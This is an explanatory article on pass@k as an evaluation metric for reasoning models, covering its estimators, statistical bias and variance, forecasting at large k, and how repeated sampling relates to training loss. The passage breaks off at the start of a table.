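# Pass@k as a metric for reasoning models: what repeated attempts measure and how it relates to training loss

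## What pass@k counts and what training loss measures

Pass@k is the probability that a language model solves a problem in at least one of k independent attempts, averaged over a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems). Researchers use it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check each attempt.

Cross-entropy loss instead measures how much probability a model gives to existing text. Developers minimise it in pretraining, the first stage of training. It falls so regularly as models grow that developers extrapolate it before committing to a large training run. Success on reasoning problems has no such simple relation to scale, partly because the two metrics average over different things.

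### How a model makes an attempt

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces an end marker or the response reaches a length limit. The resulting response is one attempt. Because each token is drawn at random, a second attempt at the same problem can follow different reasoning and reach a different answer.

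Temperature sets how random the draws are. The program divides each score z by the temperature T before converting the scores to probabilities, so token i gets a probability proportional to exp(z_i / T). If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, the more likely token rises to about 0.94 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 0.67 at 2. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so repeated attempts come out the same. Many studies add nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95.

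The best sampling temperature depends on how many attempts are allowed per problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that a model with 679 million parameters did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt and at 0.8 with a hundred. Higher temperatures produce more varied attempts, which helps when only one has to succeed. A pass@k score therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

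Pass@k also requires a verifier, which decides whether each attempt is correct. For code, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, which run the program on given inputs and check its outputs. For formal mathematics, it is a proof checker such as Lean. For ordinary mathematics problems, it compares the final answer with the known one. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) used an algebra library for this comparison, so that equivalent answers such as 1/√3 and √3/3 would match. Comparing only final answers ignores the reasoning, so a flawed solution can pass if its answer is correct.

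### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but hasn't been specifically trained to follow instructions or work through problems. In most cases, developers next use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model with the same prediction objective on a much smaller set of example responses, such as worked solutions.

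Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not use example responses. The model generates its own attempts, a verifier checks them, and training makes the rewarded attempts more probable. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which used a verification function in place of the reward model, the model trained to score responses in earlier reinforcement learning from human feedback. If a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the expected reward is the average probability that a single attempt succeeds on the training problems, so training does not target success within many attempts.

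RLVR typically starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, as *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) notes, but the order varies. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, the open model that made this kind of training famous, went through both stages twice: a small round of fine-tuning on long worked solutions, reinforcement learning, a second round of fine-tuning on the best outputs of the reinforced model, and reinforcement learning again. For one family of models in *Olmo 3* (2025), RLVR starts directly from the base model. This helps researchers isolate the effect of RLVR, because there is no intermediate stage between the models they compare.

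### From one attempt to k attempts

Take a single problem and let p be the probability that one sampled attempt solves it. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@k is the average of this quantity over the problems in the benchmark. With k = 1 the formula reduces to p, so pass@1 is the average probability that one sampled attempt succeeds. Researchers can't observe p directly, so they estimate it from a limited number of samples, which takes some care when k is large. Pass@1 is easy to estimate. For example, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, gives most models three attempts at each task and computes pass@1 as the share of correct attempts, averaged over tasks. Some papers instead report a single greedy attempt,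 which is not strictly pass@1 because greedy decoding involves no sampling.

Attempts are independent when each is sampled from the same model on the same prompt, without access to earlier attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises counting the test cases run on one program as separate attempts. Ten tests of one program are still one attempt, so the formula does not apply to them.

Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k at larger k. For example, on a benchmark of two problems, model A might solve each problem half the time, while model B nearly always solves the first and almost never solves the second.

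| | p on problem 1 | p on problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.93 |

On either problem, the probability that all ten of model A's attempts fail is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. Model B is almost certain to solve the first problem within ten attempts, but its chance on the second is only 1 − 0.98^10, or about 0.18, so its average pass@10 is about 0.59. A is clearly the better choice for someone who can run ten attempts through a proof checker, though someone who reads only the first response from each model has no reason to prefer either.

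A model's difficulty distribution is the distribution of its single-attempt success probability p across the problems of a benchmark. Pass@1 is the mean of this distribution. For larger k, pass@k also depends on the distribution's shape, and when k is large it depends mostly on the problems where p is close to zero. Pass@k must therefore be calculated for each problem before averaging. Putting model B's average of 0.5 into the formula gives 0.999 for pass@10, which is far too high.

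Success rates vary this widely in real benchmarks. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems on which one sample from their 12-billion-parameter model passes the tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula, the chance that at least one attempt passes is about 0.84 for the second problem after ten attempts, but only about 0.39 for the third after a hundred.

For any p above zero, 1 − (1 − p)^k approaches 1 as k grows. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) calls pass@k "coverage" and points out that a model that gives every possible sequence some probability would solve every problem with unlimited samples. A high score at a very large k therefore shows little about the model. The important questions are how many attempts the model needs and whether it is practical to run that many.

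### From code to mathematics

The idea of scoring a system on several tries came from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from a description. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) translated pseudocode line by line into C++ and searched combinations of candidate lines for a program that passed the tests. It measured "success rate at B", the fraction of test examples for which the system finds an accepted program within B trials. With 100 trials, the best method reached 44.7%, compared with roughly a quarter for the top-ranked translation alone. These trials were not independent samples, because the search tried candidate programs in order of decreasing probability and did not repeat any.

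Chen and colleagues credited that work with the metric, but the name pass@k and the use of independent samples come from their own paper. They introduced Codex, a language model trained further on public code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. Earlier evaluations had often scored generated code by its textual overlap with a reference solution. This penalises correct programs that are written differently, and Chen and colleagues found that the scores of right and wrong programs overlapped heavily. Running unit tests avoids this problem. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

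Within months, researchers in mathematical reasoning adopted the same idea, at first under another name. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and reported "test@N", the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in N guesses. Lewkowycz and colleagues then used the name pass@k for Minerva, a family of models with extra training on mathematical and scientific text. *LUMOS* (2026) describes pass@k as a standard metric in mathematical reasoning. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses it, with eight responses per question at a temperature of 0.6, to test whether a correct line of reasoning exists anywhere in a model's output distribution. Eight responses are too few to test this reliably when success is rare. If each response has a 2%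 chance of success (p = 0.02), all eight fail about 85% of the time.

### Voting and choosing

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. A user who wants one answer also needs a way to choose among the attempts. Several methods for choosing an answer also draw many samples, so they are easy to confuse with pass@k.

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, samples many responses and returns the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) bases the method on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do. Majority voting remains a common baseline. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) applies it to 16 responses per question for three open reasoning models on competition mathematics.

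With many samples, majority voting returns the model's most probable answer, so if that answer is wrong, more samples do not correct it. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, voting reached 97% of its large-sample accuracy by 64 samples, while pass@k kept rising because its gains come from rare successes. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 27.6% on MATH with a single greedy attempt, 43.4% with voting over 256 samples, and 84.5% on pass@256. After allowing for right answers with faulty reasoning, the researchers estimated pass@256 at somewhat above 68%, still well above the voting score.

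Best-of-N sampling generates N responses, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring. Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model to score and rank 100 solutions per problem. They call this model a verifier, but it only estimates whether a solution is correct and has no access to the answer. Such a scorer can pass over correct samples, and Chen and colleagues measured the effect of imperfect selection on HumanEval. A version of Codex with further training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of problems with one sample. Choosing the sample with the highest average log probability per token from a hundred raised this to 44.5%. Choosing with the unit tests raised it to 77.5%, which is the model's pass@100.

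Pass@k equals best-of-N with a perfect judge. In programming, tests can serve as that judge when the user has them. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason why search suits code better than open-ended writing. The terms are used loosely, though, and the paper's introduction presents a pass@200 result as a best-of-n score. Where no reliable check exists, pass@k is an upper limit on what selection from the same samples could achieve, and actual selection can fall far short of it.

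### What the loss measures

Cross-entropy loss involves no attempts at all. The evaluator takes existing text, shows the model the beginning, and records the probability q that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The loss on that token is −log q. It is 0 if the model was certain and right, about 0.69 if q was one half, and about 4.6 if q was one hundredth, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. The evaluator then moves one token along and repeats the measurement. For a text of T tokens the loss is

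L = −(1/T) × Σ log q_t,

where q_t is the probability of the t-th token given all the tokens before it.

This average is smooth because it has many terms and each one changes gradually with the model's probabilities. A slightly better prediction lowers the loss slightly, even when the model's first choice is still wrong. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a test set of about 660 million tokens, where doubling the probability of one token lowers the loss by about a billionth of a nat. HumanEval has 164 problems, so solving one more raises the score by 0.6 percentage points. One wrong digit near the end of a long solution also hardly affects the average loss over its tokens, but it causes the verifier to fail the whole attempt.

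A scaling law for loss predicts the loss of a model that nobody has trained yet from its size, its data or its compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with enough data, each doubling of the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

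where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the part that no model can remove, because natural text is itself partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants from the fit.

These laws are empirical, and their accuracy has limits. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Hoffmann formula's errors grow as the target model's compute moves further from that of the models used to fit it. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the reason cross-entropy follows a power law as still an open question. Even so, loss forecasts have been accurate enough for planning. Hoffmann and colleagues used them to choose the size and training data for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute budget.

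Early results conflict on whether models solve more problems as their loss falls. In the Codex experiments, Chen and colleagues found that test loss fell as a power law in model size, and that pass@1 and pass@100 both rose smoothly with size when each was measured at its best temperature. Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on the GSM8K training problems for 100 passes over the data. Test loss soon began to rise, yet accuracy with one guess kept improving almost throughout, while accuracy with 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then dropped. This run shows that lower loss, higher pass@1 and higher pass@k do not always go together, although they may do so more consistently in pretraining on fresh text, where a small dataset is not repeated so heavily.

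## Statistical theory: estimating pass@k from a limited number of samples

Every published pass@k score is an estimate from a finite number of attempts. The simplest method is to draw exactly k attempts per problem and report the share of problems with at least one success. This estimate is right on average but noisy, because each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen and colleagues therefore drew 200 attempts per problem for values of k up to 100 and used the extra attempts to reduce the noise.

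### Counting subsets

Suppose a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them succeed. There are C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) ways to choose k of the n attempts. A chosen set contains no success only if all k of its members come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) such sets. The share of sets with at least one success is therefore

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Chen and colleagues use this share as the estimate for one problem and average it over the benchmark. If fewer than k attempts failed, every set contains a success and the estimate is 1. With ten attempts, two successes and k = 5, there are 252 possible sets. Of these, 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.778.

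The estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value, 1 − (1 − p)^k. For k = 5, any five positions chosen before the model starts, say attempts 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9, are five independent attempts, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^5. The estimator is the fraction of all such sets of five that contain a success, so its expected value is the same probability. The sets overlap, but that does not affect the expected value of an average.

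The algebraic proof starts from the fact that c follows a binomial distribution. The expected value of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) is

Σ [C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)] × C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i),

where i runs from 0 to n − k. Writing out the factorials shows that C(n − i, k) × C(n, i) / C(n, k) equals C(n − k, i). With (1 − p)^k taken outside, the expression becomes

(1 − p)^k × Σ C(n − k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − k − i).

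The remaining sum adds up the probabilities of every possible number of successes in n − k attempts, so it equals 1. That leaves (1 − p)^k, the true probability that k attempts all fail.

Computing the formula directly causes trouble, because the binomial coefficients are enormous. C(10,000, 5,000) has more than 3,000 digits, far beyond what ordinary floating-point arithmetic can hold. Most of the factors cancel, though, and the ratio simplifies to a product of c terms,

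C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) × (1 − k/(n − c + 2)) × … × (1 − k/n).

Each term lies between 0 and 1 whenever at least k attempts failed. In the example, the product is (1 − 5/9) × (1 − 5/10) = 0.222, so the estimate is again 1 − 0.222 = 0.778.

### Why the plug-in formula is too low

A more obvious approach is the plug-in formula, which replaces p in the definition with the observed success rate c/n, giving 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. For the same ten attempts this yields 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.672, which is the true pass@5 if p really is 0.2. But c varies from one run of the experiment to the next, so a fair comparison of the two estimators has to average over all the values c could take.

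| Successes in 10 attempts | Probability if p = 0.2 | Subset estimate of pass@5 | Plug-in estimate of pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.107 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.268 | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 0.302 | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.201 | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 0.088 | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 or more | 0.033 | at least 0.996 | at least 0.969 |
| Average | | 0.672 | 0.594 |

The subset estimator averages 0.672, which matches the true pass@k, while the plug-in formula averages 0.594. The plug-in formula falls short because (1 − x)^k is convex (its graph curves upwards) for k of 2 or more, so underestimating the success rate raises the estimated probability of failure by more than an equally large overestimate lowers it. By Jensen's inequality, the average of (1 − c/n)^k is then at least (1 − p)^k, and the plug-in estimate of pass@k is too low on average. Chen and colleagues explain the same bias by noting that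 the plug-in formula amounts to drawing k attempts with replacement from the n recorded ones, so the same failure can turn up several times in one set.

This bias shrinks slowly as the number of attempts, n, grows. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remains even when n is more than five times k. For example, with p = 0.01 and k = 100, the true value is 0.634, but the plug-in formula with 500 attempts averages about 0.60. A laboratory that uses this formula can therefore raise a model's reported score just by drawing more attempts, and laboratories that use different values of n can't compare their results fairly.

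### Noise from few attempts and from few problems

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any single experiment. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) derive the variance of the subset estimate for one problem at two extremes in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. With k = 1 it is p(1 − p)/n. With k = n it is (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n), which is much larger for a hard problem. If p = 0.01 and the model makes 100 attempts, the standard deviation is about 0.01 for pass@1 and 0.48 for pass@100. The pass@100 figure is so large because 100 attempts contain only one set of 100, so the estimate can only be 0 or 1. Doubling the number of attempts to 200 reduces the standard deviation for pass@100 to about 0.30, which is a good reason to keep n well above k.

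Averaging over a benchmark's problems reduces this noise. For 30 problems, each with p = 0.01, the standard deviation of the pass@100 score would be 0.088 with 100 attempts per problem and 0.054 with 200.

The limited number of problems is a separate source of error that extra attempts don't reduce. HumanEval's 164 problems are a sample of the many more programming tasks its makers could have written. Even with unlimited attempts at each problem, Codex's pass@100 score of 70.2% would have a standard error of up to 3.6 percentage points from the choice of problems. For the same score on a 30-problem competition paper, the standard error would be up to about 8 points. Comparing two models on the same problems is somewhat more reliable, because a hard problem tends to lower both scores.

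Researchers often estimate an interval for pass@k by bootstrapping. They repeatedly redraw n attempts with replacement from the recorded ones and measure the spread of the resulting scores. This can be misleading when k is close to n, because a redrawn set behaves like n fresh attempts at a success rate of c/n. The redrawn scores therefore centre on the plug-in value, which is too low.

### Predicting pass@k beyond the number of samples

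The subset estimator is undefined when k is larger than n, because 100 attempts contain no subset of 1,000. But large values of k are often the ones of interest. For example, a developer may have tested a model only a few dozen times on each prompt but want to know how often something will happen when millions of people use it.

Kazdan and colleagues examine the usual solution, which is to compute pass@k for the values of k that the data allow, plot the results on logarithmic axes, and extend a straight line through them. They find four faults in this:

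- The points are not independent, because they all come from the same attempts. For a single problem with some successes and some failures, the estimate at one k determines the estimate at every other.
- The points have different variances, while ordinary least squares treats them as equally reliable.
- Pass@k may not follow a power law on the dataset at all.
- Where a power law does hold, it typically holds only for large k, and a small budget covers only small k.

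The last fault can make a forecast badly wrong even when the data contain no noise. Suppose the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.1. The first term dominates at small k, so extending a straight line through the values at k = 1 and k = 10 on log-log axes gives an unsolved share of about 0.03% after 10,000 attempts. The true share is 2%, some 60 times higher, because the second term shrinks slowly and by then makes up almost all of the unsolved share.

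Their alternative is to estimate the difficulty distribution and calculate pass@k from it. They assume that the values of p across the benchmark follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. If a problem's p comes from this distribution and the model makes b attempts, the probability of exactly s successes is

C(b, s) × B(s + α, b − s + β) / B(α, β),

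where B is the beta function, a standard integral that statistical software can evaluate. This is the beta-binomial likelihood. Kazdan and colleagues multiply it over all the problems and choose the α and β that make the product largest. The forecast is then the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution, which works out as

1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β).

With α = 0.5 and β = 2, for instance, pass@1 is 0.20, pass@10 is 0.61 and pass@1,000 is 0.96. The method also works well for problems that the model never solved. In the likelihood, zero successes in b attempts are evidence that p is small, whereas setting p = 0 would mean that the model could never solve the problem.

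The second part of the proposal is a rule for choosing which problems to sample. When k is large, the exact value of p for an easy problem hardly matters, because the model will solve it whether p is 0.25 or 0.75. Kazdan and colleagues therefore give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favour of the one with the fewest attempts. After its first success, a problem gets no more attempts until every other problem has also been solved once, so most of the budget goes to problems the model has yet to solve. They support the rule with a theorem that the variance of the plug-in estimate is smallest when the number of attempts at each problem is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k − 1). This quantity is largest at p = 1/(2k), or one success in 2,000 attempts when k is 1,000. The theorem assumes that p is known, and they only conjecture that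 adaptive sampling also reduces the variance of the beta-binomial forecast.

They tested the forecasts on existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem from Code Contests (competitive programming), MATH, and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests where success means an attack got past the model's safeguards. Each method received between 10 and 10,000 attempts in total and had to predict pass@k for k from 100 to 10,000. With 128 problems, even the largest budget allows only about 78 attempts per problem, so the longest forecasts were for a k more than a hundred times that number.

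The beta-binomial method with adaptive sampling came closest to the recorded values across models and datasets. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of its competitors', so its typical error was less than about a third as large. The straight-line forecasts often exceeded 1, and Kazdan and colleagues had to cap them. This happened partly because they fitted log pass@k as a linear function of log k, which has no upper limit. Fitting a power law to −log pass@k would have kept the forecasts from exceeding 1. An earlier method by several of the same researchers, which sorted the observed success rates into bins before fitting a beta distribution, consistently underestimated pass@k at large k.

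These results are good evidence for modelling the difficulty distribution, although the recorded values are uncertain at the largest k. At k = 10,000, the reference estimate uses exactly k attempts, the number at which its variance is greatest. The evidence for adaptive sampling is weaker. Kazdan and colleagues found its benefit hard to isolate on the real datasets and relied on simulations. In one simulation, half of the 100 problems had p = 0.3 and the other half were impossible. Uniform sampling made too few attempts on the impossible problems to distinguish them from merely hard ones, so its forecasts were too high, while the adaptive rule converged quickly. When most problems were hard, the two rules distributed attempts similarly, and adaptive sampling gave little or no benefit.

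A beta distribution also implies that pass@k approaches 1 as k grows, so if a benchmark contains impossible problems, the distribution can approximate its pass@k only over a limited range of k.

### What independence requires

All of these formulas assume independent attempts. A system that reads the error messages from its last program before trying again violates this assumption, because its second attempt's probability of success depends on what went wrong in the first.

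When later attempts depend on earlier ones, the chance of at least one success can rise or fall. Suppose the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.1. Three independent attempts would then succeed at least once with probability 0.27. If useful feedback raises the chance to 0.3 on each later attempt, that probability rises to 0.56. If the system gets stuck on its first idea and the chance falls to 0.02 on each later attempt, it drops to 0.14. The subset estimator also fails here because it treats all attempts as interchangeable, and a third attempt after two rounds of feedback is not equivalent to a first. The sound approach is to count the whole sequence of tries and repairs as one attempt, restart the system from scratch n times, and let c be the number of restarts that succeed.

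Drawing many samples from a coding agent is expensive because one run can involve dozens of steps, so evaluators may be tempted to get a larger n without more runs. *Beyond Pass@k* works out what happens when an evaluator sets n to the number of unit tests for a single program and c to the number it passes. An incorrect program that passes four of its ten tests gets a pass@5 of 0.976. An incorrect program that passes two of five, also 40%, gets 1.000, because with n = k = 5 a single passed test is enough for a perfect score.

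The same paper measured the error in a simulation of three agents with eight runs on each of ten tasks. The misapplied formula gave an average pass@5 of 0.966, compared with 0.042 when only runs that passed at least 95% of their tests counted as successes. This gap depends on how the simulation generates partial successes, so it is weak evidence about real benchmarks. In a small trial with real software, an agent passed 80% of the hidden tests on average across five tasks but fully solved only one.

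### The Bayesian alternative

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar et al., 2025) argues that researchers should stop using pass@k to rank models. It proposes a Bayesian estimate of each model's average success probability, which starts with a prior distribution over the unknown p for each question and updates it with the observed attempts. With a uniform prior, where every value of p is equally likely beforehand, c successes in N attempts give a posterior mean of (c + 1)/(N + 2). The model's score is the average of these means over the questions. The method also works for graded answers, such as those with partial credit, and can use results from an older version of a model as its prior.

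It also yields an uncertainty for each score without bootstrapping. The posterior variance for one question is (c + 1)(N − c + 1) / ((N + 2)²(N + 3)), which stays above zero even when the model got every attempt right or every attempt wrong. A difference between two models' scores is reliable if it is large relative to their combined uncertainty. Hariri and colleagues simulated two models with average success probabilities of 0.608 and 0.621 on 30 questions. With 80 attempts per question, the models were ranked correctly 83.7% of the time, and 95% confidence required about 199 attempts. These calculations treat the questions as fixed, so they leave out the error from having only 30 of them.

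The main experiment ranked 11 models on four mathematics competitions, with 80 trials each, where one trial is an attempt at every question. The researchers measured how many trials a ranking needed before it matched the reference ranking and stayed that way. On HMMT'25, the best of pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8 needed about 69.5 trials on average, compared with 44.2 for the Bayesian score. On BrUMO'25, the figures were 48.5 and 27.1. Pass@k often failed to settle on AIME'24 and AIME'25. The paper gives conflicting results for the Bayesian score on AIME'25, which converged according to a figure caption but not according to the main text. When the researchers ranked 20 models instead of 11, no ranking settled within 80 trials on any of the four competitions.

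However, the reference ranking in this experiment is based on average accuracy over all 80 trials, which is pass@1. The experiment therefore measures how quickly each method reproduces a pass@1 ranking, which favors methods that estimate pass@1. The simulations with known success probabilities have the same limitation, because they also define the true ranking by average success.

Pass@k can disagree with this reference and still be right. In the earlier two-problem example, model A solves each problem half the time, while model B nearly always solves the first and rarely the second. If B's chance on the second problem were 0.06 instead of 0.02, B would lead on pass@1, by 0.52 to 0.50, but A would still lead on pass@10, by 0.999 to 0.73. No number of trials would make the pass@10 ranking match the reference, and the reference would be the wrong ranking for someone with ten attempts and a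 reliable verifier. Some of the failures to settle on the AIME papers could reflect real disagreements like this one. A fairer test of noise would compare pass@8 from a few trials with pass@8 from many.

With a uniform prior, the Bayesian score equals (N × average accuracy + 1)/(N + 2), which Hariri and colleagues prove always ranks models in the same order as plain average accuracy. The Bayesian part of the method therefore doesn't explain the faster convergence either. Their experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's title: someone who wants to rank models by single-attempt success should average the attempts and report the uncertainty, because pass@k converges slowly to the same ranking and is sometimes misleading.

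Bayesian methods can also estimate pass@k itself, by averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over the posterior distribution of p. For two successes in ten attempts and a uniform prior, this gives a pass@5 of 0.705. The choice of prior is critical for hard problems and large k. If a model fails all ten attempts at a problem, a uniform prior still gives a pass@100 of 0.90, because ten failures are consistent with a success rate of a few per cent. A prior with much more weight near zero, such as a beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 1, gives 0.21 from the same ten failures. Fitting the prior to the whole benchmark, as Kazdan and colleagues do, at least uses results from the other problems to judge which of these is more plausible.

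## Repeated-sampling experiments: how success grows with the number of attempts

Research on how pass@k grows with k largely starts from the 2024 experiments of Brown and colleagues, who made up to 10,000 attempts per problem. AlphaCode had earlier made even more attempts on a single task, competitive programming, and kept improving up to a million samples per problem. Brown and colleagues wanted to know whether such gains appear across many tasks and models, and whether they follow a predictable curve.

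### Gains from thousands of attempts

The experiments tested two open models from Meta, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, on four benchmarks: random samples of 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, 130 MATH problems translated into the formal language of the Lean proof checker (MiniF2F-MATH), and 140 competitive programming problems from CodeContests. A fifth benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, requires a model to fix real bugs in open-source software. The experiments on it used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct inside a framework that lets the model search and edit files. Attempts were limited to 250 per bug because each one is a long, costly exchange between the model and the framework.

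They then ran smaller and older models on MATH and CodeContests. These included Gemma, from Google, and Pythia, a family of eight open research models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

| Model | Benchmark | Fewer attempts | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (1) | 56% (250) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 82.9% (100) | 98.4% (10,000) |
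| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% (1) | 57% (10,000) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% (1) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia, all eight sizes | CodeContests | 0% (1) | 0% (10,000) |

The weakest models made some of the sharpest gains. Pythia-160M, a tiny model even by 2024 standards, reached the right final answer at least once on more than half of the MATH problems, although some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Luck is much less likely to produce a program that passes a full set of tests, and the Pythia models made 1.4 million attempts each on CodeContests without success. Brown and colleagues suspect this is because Pythia saw too little code in training.

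Repeated sampling can also be cheaper than using a stronger model. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the same framework, fixed 26.7% for $51. When Brown and colleagues compared the two Llama models at equal compute, the 8-billion-parameter model had the higher pass@k on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, but on CodeContests fewer attempts with the 70-billion-parameter model almost always worked better.

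The price comparison favours the DeepSeek model in one respect, because the tests used to score the benchmark also show which of the model's attempts succeeded. A programmer with a new bug often has no test for the right fix, and would have to choose among five candidate patches some other way.

### The power law and the puzzle behind it

Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula describes many of their curves. Written with positive constants a and b, it is

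−log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b).

The constant a determines pass@1, which equals e^(−a) in the formula. The exponent b determines how quickly pass@k rises, because each tenfold increase in k divides −log(pass@k) by 10^b, which is roughly 2 when b = 0.3. With that exponent, a model that solves 10% of problems would solve about 32% with ten times as many attempts, 56% with a hundred times as many, and 75% with a thousand times as many.

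Llama-3-8B-Instruct's results on MiniF2F-MATH clearly depart from the formula, and it can't be fitted to Pythia's results on CodeContests because they are all zero. Brown and colleagues describe these laws as less exact than the scaling laws for training loss.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that a power law is surprising here. On any single problem, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. If p = 0.01, the chance that every attempt fails is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000. A power law falls far more slowly. With b = 1, ten times as many attempts reduce failures only about tenfold once most problems are solved.

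Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the curve for each of the 128 MATH problems, using the Pythia attempts that Brown and colleagues recorded, and found the exponential decline on every problem. This result was almost guaranteed, because the standard estimator computes a problem's whole curve from one count of successes. Still, since the decline is exponential on each problem, the power law has to come from averaging over problems.

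### How exponential curves average to a power law

The uniform distribution is the easiest case to work through. Suppose the values of p on a benchmark are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average probability that k attempts all fail is the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which equals 1/(k + 1). Therefore

pass@k = 1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1).

This gives a pass@k of 0.5 for one attempt, 0.9 for nine and 0.99 for 99. If every problem had p = 0.5 instead, pass@1 would still be 0.5, but pass@9 would be 0.998.

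The difference comes from the hardest problems. After 99 attempts on the uniform benchmark, 95% of the problems still unsolved have a success rate p below 0.03. Multiplying k by ten solves most of these, and those left have success rates about ten times lower. Each problem's failure probability falls exponentially with k, but the average falls more slowly because the remaining problems are increasingly hard.

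Without the hardest problems, the power law disappears. If p is spread evenly between 0.01 and 1, the unsolved share after 999 attempts is about 0.00000004, compared with 0.001 when p is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let f(p) be the density of the difficulty distribution, meaning the share of problems in a narrow range around p divided by the width of that range. Suppose that close to zero f(p) behaves like C·p^(b − 1), for some positive constants C and b. Then for large k,

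−log(pass@k) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, a standard extension of the factorial. They also prove the converse under mild regularity conditions: if the benchmark average follows a power law with exponent b at large k, the density near zero must have this form.

The first half of the proof is short. The average failure probability is the integral of (1 − p)^k·f(p). For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which almost vanishes unless p is around 1/k or smaller, so only the density near zero matters. Replacing f(p) with C·p^(b − 1) and substituting u = kp turns the integral into

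C·k^(−b) × ∫ u^(b − 1) e^(−u) du.

The remaining integral is the definition of Γ(b), which does not depend on k. When x is small, −log(1 − x) is close to x, so −log(pass@k) follows the same power law as the failure probability. For the uniform distribution, C = 1 and b = 1, so the failure probability falls as 1/k.

When the exponent is below 1, the density rises steeply as p approaches zero, so there are many very hard problems. All the Pythia models have exponents below 1 on MATH. The table gives the constants that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted for four of the models, and the pass@k values these constants imply.

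| Model | a | b | Implied pass@10 | Implied pass@10,000 |
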